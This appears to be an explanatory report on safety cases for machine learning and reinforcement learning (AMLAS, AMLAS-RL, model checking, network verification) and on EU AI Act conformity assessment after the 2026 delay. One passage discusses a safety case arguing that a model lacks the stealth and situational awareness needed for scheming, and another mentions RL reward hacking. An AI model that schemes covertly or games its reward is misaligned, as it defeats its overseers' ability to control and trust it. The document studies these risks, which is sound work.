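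The first formal safety cases were made in the UK nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In the 1970s, a UK committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged thoughtless compliance and quickly went out of date (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). With a safety case, the operator must instead explain why its own controls are adequate. The practice later spread to railways, oil platforms and the armed forces, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists the FDA among the regulators that promote it.

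### What AMLAS added for machine learning

In 2021, the York group extended the practice to machine learning with *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues. Earlier templates for such arguments didn't show how to connect the argument to the work of building a model. AMLAS has six stages, covering scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with a partly written argument that engineers complete with their own evidence.

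*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that must recognise stop signs. The safety requirement is to detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. Engineers translate this into a minimum score on a standard measure of object detection, then check that the model reaches it in rain, fog and glare. They also have to explain why the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete.

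AMLAS was written for supervised learning, but Festor, Jia and colleagues applied it to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. They retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each. Doctors had made hazardous decisions at 2.2% of the recorded time points. The original system would have done so at 2.0%, and the retrained one at 1.9%.

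These counts don't require off-policy evaluation, because they concern what the system recommends, not what happens to patients afterwards, but they depend on the definitions. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated about 54% of the time, and Festor and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

The estimated benefits are much less believable. Festor and colleagues estimate the value of the doctors' policy at 0, the original system's at 99.5 and the retrained one's at 90. If survival still earned 100 points and death lost 100, a value of 0 means that half the patients die, and 99.5 means that almost none do. In the data for the original system, 22.5% of patients died.

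### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle has to reach a goal in an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all in random positions. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

Stage 1, scoping, is the same as in AMLAS and produces the safety requirements:

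- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

These limits suit a demonstration, but few warehouses would accept a vehicle that fails four missions in ten.

Stage 2 turns these into requirements on the learned component. For the stop-sign detector, engineers could set a score for individual outputs, but a single wheel command is rarely safe or unsafe, so AMLAS-RL applies the requirements to the trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions. The vehicle's policy controls all its movements, so the three requirements apply to it unchanged. The engineers also note that the limits on unsafe zones and collisions may conflict with reaching the goal, since the shortest route may cross an unsafe zone.

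AMLAS-RL differs most from its predecessor, AMLAS, in Stage 3, which now produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of data sets. The four standards for data now apply to the environment that generates the experience. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics accurately, cover the full range of operating conditions and supply the same kind of sensor readings as the real vehicle. Training must also revisit important situations often enough. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it.

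Imrie and colleagues state that their simulator captures the vehicle perfectly. The claim is reasonable for a vehicle that exists only in the simulator, but the makers of a real vehicle would have to support it with evidence.

Stage 4 produces the trained policy and a log of design decisions, including the reward. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the goal, and loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. In 1,000 internal test missions, it reached the goal in 60.2% and hit the obstacle in 7.6%. The other 32% must have run out of energy, because nothing else ended a mission.

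The design may explain many of these failures. The reward has no term for energy, the policy's 48 inputs are all distance-sensor readings, and training runs could last 500 steps, twice as long as the energy supply lasts. The policy therefore had no information about its remaining energy and little incentive to finish quickly. Imrie and colleagues don't discuss this, but they recorded the reward, inputs and training plan, so a reader can find the problem without seeing the code.

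In stage 5, the verification team ran 500 random missions and another 250 that started close to the obstacle. It also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle from 5,000 further runs.

| | Internal tests | Random missions | Starts near the obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
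| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They recommend returning to stage 3.

The general pass is weak evidence that the vehicle's true success rate is above 60%, because the margin of error on 60.2% over 1,000 missions is about three percentage points. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would still score 60% or more about a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 60%, the vehicle would have needed about 626 successes, and it had 602. Its failure on success rate near the obstacle is also uncertain, because 250 missions give a margin of six points.

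The tests also don't properly check the second requirement, which limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, because the table reports only averages. If three-quarters of missions spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent 49, the average would be 16, but a quarter of missions would break the limit.

In Stage 6, engineers test the policy within the complete system. They log sequences of behaviour as well as individual errors, because the cause of a bad step may lie much earlier. They also look for reward hacking, such as a vehicle always driving in reverse and damaging its cargo. If faults remain, they might add a shield that overrides dangerous actions. The example vehicle did not reach this stage, and Imrie and colleagues don't report a second round of training.

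In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated drone that kept a safe distance in every test under normal conditions, but in only 55% of tests in heavy wind. They then added wind to its training, and in the second round the figure rose to 95%. Each round needs fresh tests, as with a bank's regression suite.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

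The developers of the vehicle had to guess how large each penalty should be. In constrained RL, they set a limit directly, and the system looks for a policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d,

where rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is a separate cost and d is the limit. For the unsafe zones, cₜ would be 1 for each step inside one and d would be 20. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raises λ while the average cost is above the limit, and lowers it when the cost falls below.

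This approach can scale about as far as ordinary deep RL, since it adds little computation. But it proves very little about the finished policy, because training a neural network may not produce a solution within the limit. The limit also applies to the average, so individual missions can exceed it. Developers can instead assign a cost of 1 to each mission that exceeds 20 steps and set d at 0.01, which limits the share of such missions to 1%. They still have to test whether the trained policy complies.

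### Probabilistic model checking

A probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of an event in a model with known transition probabilities. Suppose that at each step in open space, the vehicle has a 10% chance of reaching the goal, a 2% chance of moving close to the obstacle, and an 88% chance of staying in open space. Once close, it has a 30% chance of a collision and a 70% chance of returning to open space. If x is the chance of an eventual collision from open space and y is the chance from close to the obstacle, then

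x = 0.02y + 0.88x and y = 0.3 + 0.7x.

The solution is x ≈ 5.7%. It covers missions of every possible length, with no sampling error from the calculation itself.

The proof applies only to the model, not to the vehicle itself. Imrie and colleagues reduced each state to the vehicle's status, its remaining energy and its distances to the obstacle and unsafe zones, leaving out its speed and direction, which could affect the chance of a collision. They also estimated the transition probabilities from runs in the same simulator, so the close match between the model's 60.4% and the test results is not independent confirmation.

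Model checkers can handle millions of states, but there may be too little data to build a model that large. With 251 energy levels, four statuses and 50 bands for each distance, the vehicle's model would have about 2.5 million states. The 5,000 runs probably contained about 700,000 steps, so most of those states would have no data. Engineers can use wider bands, but the model then treats more situations as identical.

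A proof also depends on engineers giving the program the right property to check. The printed equations in Imrie and colleagues' paper label a collision as state 2 and reaching the goal as state 3, then require state 2 in at least 60% of missions and state 3 in at most 10%. Read literally, they require the vehicle to crash in most missions. The reported results suggest that the mistake is only in the paper, but a model checker given the same equations would have checked the wrong property just as rigorously.

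### Neural-network verification

Neural-network verification proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given region. Suppose a simple controller brakes whenever z = 3 − 5d + 0.5v is positive, where d is the distance to an obstacle and v is the speed. At d = 0.3 and v = 1, z is 2. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, z can change by at most 0.55, so the controller brakes for every combination of errors within that range.

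A neural network contains many units that output zero when their input is negative. Each unit whose input could be either positive or negative splits a proof into two cases, so 40 such units can produce about a trillion cases. Software can rule out many of them without examining each one, but Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the methods could not handle the networks in many industrial applications. A successful proof usually covers only small changes to chosen inputs. It is also limited to one decision, so proving that a whole journey is safe also requires a model of how the vehicle moves.

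Dong, Huang and colleagues argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that requiring zero failures is unnecessary and unrealistic. They estimate how often the network fails in different regions of its inputs, such as clear and foggy images, and weight each rate by how often that region occurs in use. This approach scales better than proof but is less certain, and it depends on knowing how often conditions such as fog occur.

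### Persuasion and confidence

In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*). The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the official review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave, who led the review, found that the safety case had missed the main dangers and that a careful one would have prevented the loss.

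Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that they encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a case without this bias. *NYTimes*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, says that reviewers have the same bias and favors fixed rules based on past experience over safety cases. Such rules are weak for learned controllers because there is so little past experience to base them on.

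Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. To counter it, Hawkins recommends looking for objections after adding each layer of the argument, then having independent reviewers examine the whole case.

Reviewers also have to decide how much confidence to place in a safety case. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for calculating this and found examples where nine of them gave implausible results. One of the methods uses weighted averages. Suppose engineers are certain that a proof is correct but also certain that it proves the wrong property, as it would with the swapped labels. Averaging these two judgments with equal weight gives 50% confidence, even though the proof is worthless as evidence.

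Multiplying probabilities can be misleading. If a safety case depends on five claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 77% only if the claims are independent. The vehicle's internal tests, verification tests and mathematical model all depend on one simulator, so one fault in it could invalidate all three. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against combining evidence without checking for shared causes of error like this. It seems better to list the shared assumptions than to calculate a single confidence figure.

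### SAFE-RL's questions

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFE-RL, which is meant to reduce confirmation bias by replacing claims with 17 questions. Developers must support each answer with evidence or an explanation. One question is whether the system can detect situations outside its training. Others concern limits on its actions, automatic overrides and what a human overseer can see.

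Three RL specialists, two of them co-authors, tried AMLAS-RL on projects involving drones and ground vehicles. When asked about unfamiliar situations, one admitted to having no complete answer and assumed that the drone would have some way to detect them. This admission is useful, and a developer writing to persuade might have left it out. But the published examples only describe features, some of them still planned, and include no test results.

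AMLAS-RL requires much more work, but it produces measurable requirements, which a separate team tests. SAFE-RL's questions would fit well at the start of the AMLAS-RL process. The question about detecting risks during operation, for example, might have led the developers to notice that the policy had no access to the vehicle's energy level.

### Safety cases for foundation models

AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have taken up safety cases since 2024, mostly for catastrophic risks. Feakins and colleagues observe that much of this work consists of sketches and templates, and that it focuses on justifying the release of a finished model. They contrast this with aviation, where engineers argue that an aircraft is safe based on decisions made throughout its design as well as its test results.

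Google DeepMind published a more complete case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. The company argues that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests suggest that Gemini lacks at least one.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) praised the clarity of the argument but found serious gaps. The safety case doesn't define severe harm or specify which tools and safeguards are part of the system. The reviewers judged that the tests only weakly support the claim that the model would lack the abilities needed for scheming in actual use. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment.

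The reviewers' strongest objection is that severe harm may not require stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. Neither failure involved deception, though only the second exceeded the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion for severe harm.

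The review supports the defenders' view that a written argument helps outsiders find weak assumptions. But six people spent about four person-months on one round of review, and at that rate a supervisor would need about 33 person-years to review 100 cases. The reviewers didn't estimate their overall confidence because too many objections remained unresolved.

A bank or hospital could make a much narrower claim. A bank could claim, for example, that its assistant gives a wrong answer about payment pauses in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The case would have to specify the model version, tools, users and conditions it covers. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for AI agents, that evidence from one deployment doesn't count towards another. If the supplier replaces the model, the bank can use the case to identify which tests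 to repeat.

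## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which the maker of a product shows that it meets EU legal requirements before selling it. The law fixes this procedure, whereas developers can write a safety case in whatever form makes the argument clearest. The EU has long applied conformity assessment to toys, lifts and medical devices, and the AI Act of 2024 extends it to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The duties for most of these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them.

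### How the EU certifies a product

The AI Act sets only general requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Commission has asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks whether each standard reflects the law and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't use one has to show compliance another way.

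Either the company or a notified body must then check the product. Under the first procedure, called internal control, the company verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the product as the documentation describes. A notified body, which carries out the other procedure, is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved for the task.

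In both cases the company signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the product's compliance, and adds the CE marking. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the letters "CE". A buyer who sees no number can infer that nobody outside the company had to approve the product.

A system assessed through internal control has a CE marking but no certificate from a notified body. In a sales brochure, "CE-certified" may therefore mean only that the seller assessed the system itself and found it compliant.

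### The duties on high-risk systems

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, then sells it or uses it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out the requirements. The table illustrates them for three systems.

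| Duty | Credit-scoring model | Software that flags bleeding on head scans | Controller that reconnects power lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Look for groups the model wrongly refuses | Look for kinds of bleeding it misses | Look for actions that could start a blackout |
| Data | Use past loans that resemble today's applications | Use scans from hospitals and scanners like those it will serve | Use simulated runs that cover real grid conditions |
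| Logging | Record inputs, score and model version | Record each scan, result and software version | Record readings, actions and overrides |
| Transparency | Tell the lender how accurate the model is for different groups | Tell the hospital the sensitivity and specificity | Tell the operator when not to rely on it |
| Human oversight | Let an underwriter overturn the score | Let a radiologist disregard the result | Let the operator block actions or take over |
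| Accuracy and robustness | Check predicted defaults against actual ones | Check results on unfamiliar scanners | Check performance with false readings |

The Act sets no numerical pass marks. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, and they must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. Setting thresholds in advance stops a provider from lowering them after seeing the results, but the provider can still choose low ones at the start. Suppose a lender plans to test its model on pairs of past borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, and requires it to rate the defaulter as riskier in at least 65% of pairs. The model does so in 72% and passes. A supervisor could object that 65% is too low for deciding who gets a mortgage, but probably only once the model is in use.

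The Act's data requirement was plainly written with supervised learning in mind. Training, validation and testing sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. A grid controller that learns in a simulator has no fixed training set, but its simulated experience seems to fit the Act's definition of training data, which is data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. The sensible reading is therefore that the simulator must represent the real grid. AMLAS-RL similarly applies its data standards to the training environment.

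Logs must be kept for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. A lender should keep them much longer so it can find out which version of the model approved a loan that later defaults.

### A credit-scoring model

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI systems are high-risk. The fifth includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud.

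The Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. A language model that only copies figures from applicants' bank statements might qualify. Systems that profile people, by using their personal data to evaluate or predict something about them, can't use the exemption, which rules out credit scorers. Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt, and if they decide it is, they must document that assessment and register the system. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Cooley reports that the Parliament and the Council refused.

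A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is both provider and deployer. The Act prescribes internal control for this model, so the bank chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and signs the declaration. The Act prescribes the same procedure for every other area in Annex III except biometrics, where a provider can choose internal control if it fully applies harmonised standards.

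Internal control doesn't require the people who check the model to be independent of those who built it. SR 11-7, the withdrawn US guidance, called for independent challenge but didn't require anyone to sign a legal declaration. Under the Act, the bank must also register its model in an EU database and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years, so a careless declaration may be discovered later. The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring without a new law, but must consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

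If a bank follows EU financial rules on internal governance, the Act treats it as having met most of the requirement for a quality management system. The bank must still meet the Act's requirements for risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents.

### An AI medical device

The scan-reading software is instead high-risk under Article 6(1). This applies when an AI system is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Manufacturers can assess software in the lowest risk class themselves, so it isn't high-risk by this route and the AI Act doesn't add an outside assessment.

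The notified body that assesses the device also assesses it against the AI Act, using one set of technical documentation. A certificate under the Act lasts at most five years for this kind of product. The quality of the assessment depends on the notified body's knowledge, and a body with long experience of infusion pumps may know little about neural networks. The 2026 amendments introduce codes that specify which products and AI technologies each body is competent to assess.

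They also let existing device bodies, under certain conditions, assess AI systems for 18 months before needing a designation under the AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), that period began on 27 July 2026. It therefore ends about six months before the duties for medical devices start in August 2028. If too few bodies have obtained the designation by then, manufacturers could be unable to get safe products certified.

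Some of the Act's duties may never apply in full to devices, because the Commission can limit them where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit.

### A safety component of the electricity grid

Annex III also covers AI systems used as safety components in supplying electricity. Whether it covers a grid controller therefore depends on the definition of "safety component", which the 2026 amendments changed. A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of matters such as efficiency, automation or convenience don't count.

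Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls the amended Act's test for safety components narrower, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one, whatever its purpose. For example, a program that reconnects substations solely to save money on redispatch should count, because a wrong action could cut off power to a hospital. A program that predicts next month's maintenance costs should not count.

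Advisory tools are harder to classify. If a tool recommends a dangerous reconnection and the operator accepts it, the provider could argue that the operator's decision, not the tool's failure, endangered people. That argument is weak when the operator has only a few minutes to decide.

The provider of the grid controller assesses it through internal control, so an operator that builds its own controller would do the assessment itself. The controller is registered at national level instead of in the EU database. The Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but specifies no measure of resilience, so the operator would have to choose its own measures, such as the survival and recovery times that researchers use for grid agents.

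Two other provisions fit power grids poorly. Human overseers must be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state, but stopping a controller while a line is overloaded may be unsafe. The provider would have to design a fallback, such as handing control to conventional software. The second problem is that the Act counts disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if the disruption is serious and irreversible. A six-hour blackout is reversible, so it might count only if it harmed people, property or the environment.

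### The 2026 delay

The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as the credit model and the grid controller, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI embedded in regulated products, including medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. (The amendments also moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Commission will add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead.)

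The official reason is that standards, other guidance and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

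A bank can assess its credit model even when standards are late. Standards are voluntary, and the bank would use internal control with or without them. Without them, the bank is less certain that its evidence is sufficient, but that is a stronger reason for lenient enforcement at first than for having no duties at all. The Commission could also have written common specifications, which the Act allows when standards are late and which give the same presumption of conformity.

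The delay leaves the people whom the systems judge with less protection. A lender that decides 300,000 applications a year will decide another 400,000 during the extra 16 months. Other laws still protect these applicants, including by giving them rights to an explanation, and medical devices still need assessment by a notified body under device law. People probably lose the most protection where no sector regulator already examines the system.

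The delay also increases the number of systems that may escape the duties. A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design changes significantly later, and the same rule applies to new copies of the same model. A lender that launches a scoring model on 1 December 2027 could therefore use it for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches an identical model two days later would need one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A fixed scorecard could keep this exemption for a long time, but a product built on a frequently updated language model would probably lose it sooner.

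### The state of the standards

Only one of the standards gives a presumption of conformity so far. The table uses the statuses that Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July, updated with later news about the first standard.

| Standard | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published; reference in the Official Journal since October 2026 |
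| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Consultation to 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Consultation to 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Consultation to 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Consultation to 16 July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation finished; new vote to follow |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Consultation expected in September 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | Consultation expected in September 2026 |

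EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A week later, the European Parliament described the other standards as still under development.

The standards do not yet give banks or hospitals numerical performance targets. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the published standard covers how providers in any sector should set up and maintain a quality management system. A company could follow such a standard perfectly and still sell an inaccurate model. The draft standards on risk, logging, bias and data are also general. They may specify useful methods, but they are unlikely to set a minimum sensitivity for detecting brain bleeds because they must also suit products such as recruitment software. Providers will probably have to keep setting their own thresholds or take them from medical and financial practice.

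The attempt to speed up the work has also drawn criticism. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a delayed standard if its public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that comments from the consultation would have to wait for the next version, so faults that commenters find could remain in the first. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the faster process, which also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group, could undermine consensus. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote.

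On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how these standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because a harmonised standard largely determines what a vague legal requirement means in practice.

### Building on another company's model

The lender in the earlier example uses an outside supplier's language model to rate loan applications. The finished system is a credit scorer, and the lender is its provider, with all the duties in the table. The lender can meet many of these duties itself, but only the supplier knows how it trained the model and what each update changes.

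Three provisions of the Act are meant to close this gap. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them, with exceptions for some open-source models. The supplier of a model used in a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help it will give. If a company turns a finished general-purpose product, such as a chatbot, into a high-risk system, it becomes the provider of that system, and the original provider must share technical documentation and known failure modes and allow access for testing.

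The original provider can avoid this last duty by clearly specifying that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, and a line in the terms of use might be enough. The written agreement is more promising, but its value depends on bargaining power. A large bank may get advance notice of updates and a fixed model version, while a small lender may have to accept the supplier's usual terms. The Commission's AI Office can publish template contract terms, which would help small companies, but suppliers don't have to use them.

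There is no harmonised standard for this documentation either. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had requested no standards for general-purpose models and had instead pointed developers to a code of practice. Following the code gives no presumption of conformity. Even with excellent documentation, the lender would have to test its whole system. If it can't get the information it needs, it should choose another model or give the language model a smaller role.

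### Updates and continued learning

A conformity assessment covers the system as it was when assessed, so the Act requires a new one after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Suppose the lender's first assessment describes how it will refit the model's weights every three months, using the same inputs, and which tests each new version must pass. A refit that follows this plan is not a substantial modification. If the lender later adds data on applicants' shopping habits, it probably needs a new assessment, because it did not plan the change and the new data could make the model less accurate or less fair. If it starts using the score to select tenants, the intended purpose has changed.

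An update by the supplier of a foundation model is harder to classify. It makes more sense to require the lender to specify in advance how the system must perform after a replacement and how the lender will test this, much as the FDA is considering for its change control plans. If the lender only had to write in its first assessment that it expects the supplier to replace the model from time to time, it could argue that every replacement was foreseen, and the rule would hardly ever apply to language models.

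For systems that keep learning in use, the Act doesn't require a new conformity assessment for changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the first assessment and documented. The provider of a continually learning grid controller can't list every policy the controller might learn, but it could set fixed limits, such as which substations the controller may reconnect, the highest line loading it may cause, and the tests each new policy must pass before it is used. The Act doesn't specify whether changes within such limits count as predetermined. If they don't, the provider would be safer freezing the policy and assessing each new version.

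The consequences of a substantial modification also depend on who does the assessment. A manufacturer of scan-reading software must return to its notified body, which may take months, while the lender repeats its own internal control, which could be quick if its tests are automated. But the lender is also the first to decide whether a change is substantial, and an outsider may learn of a wrong decision only by asking for the records.
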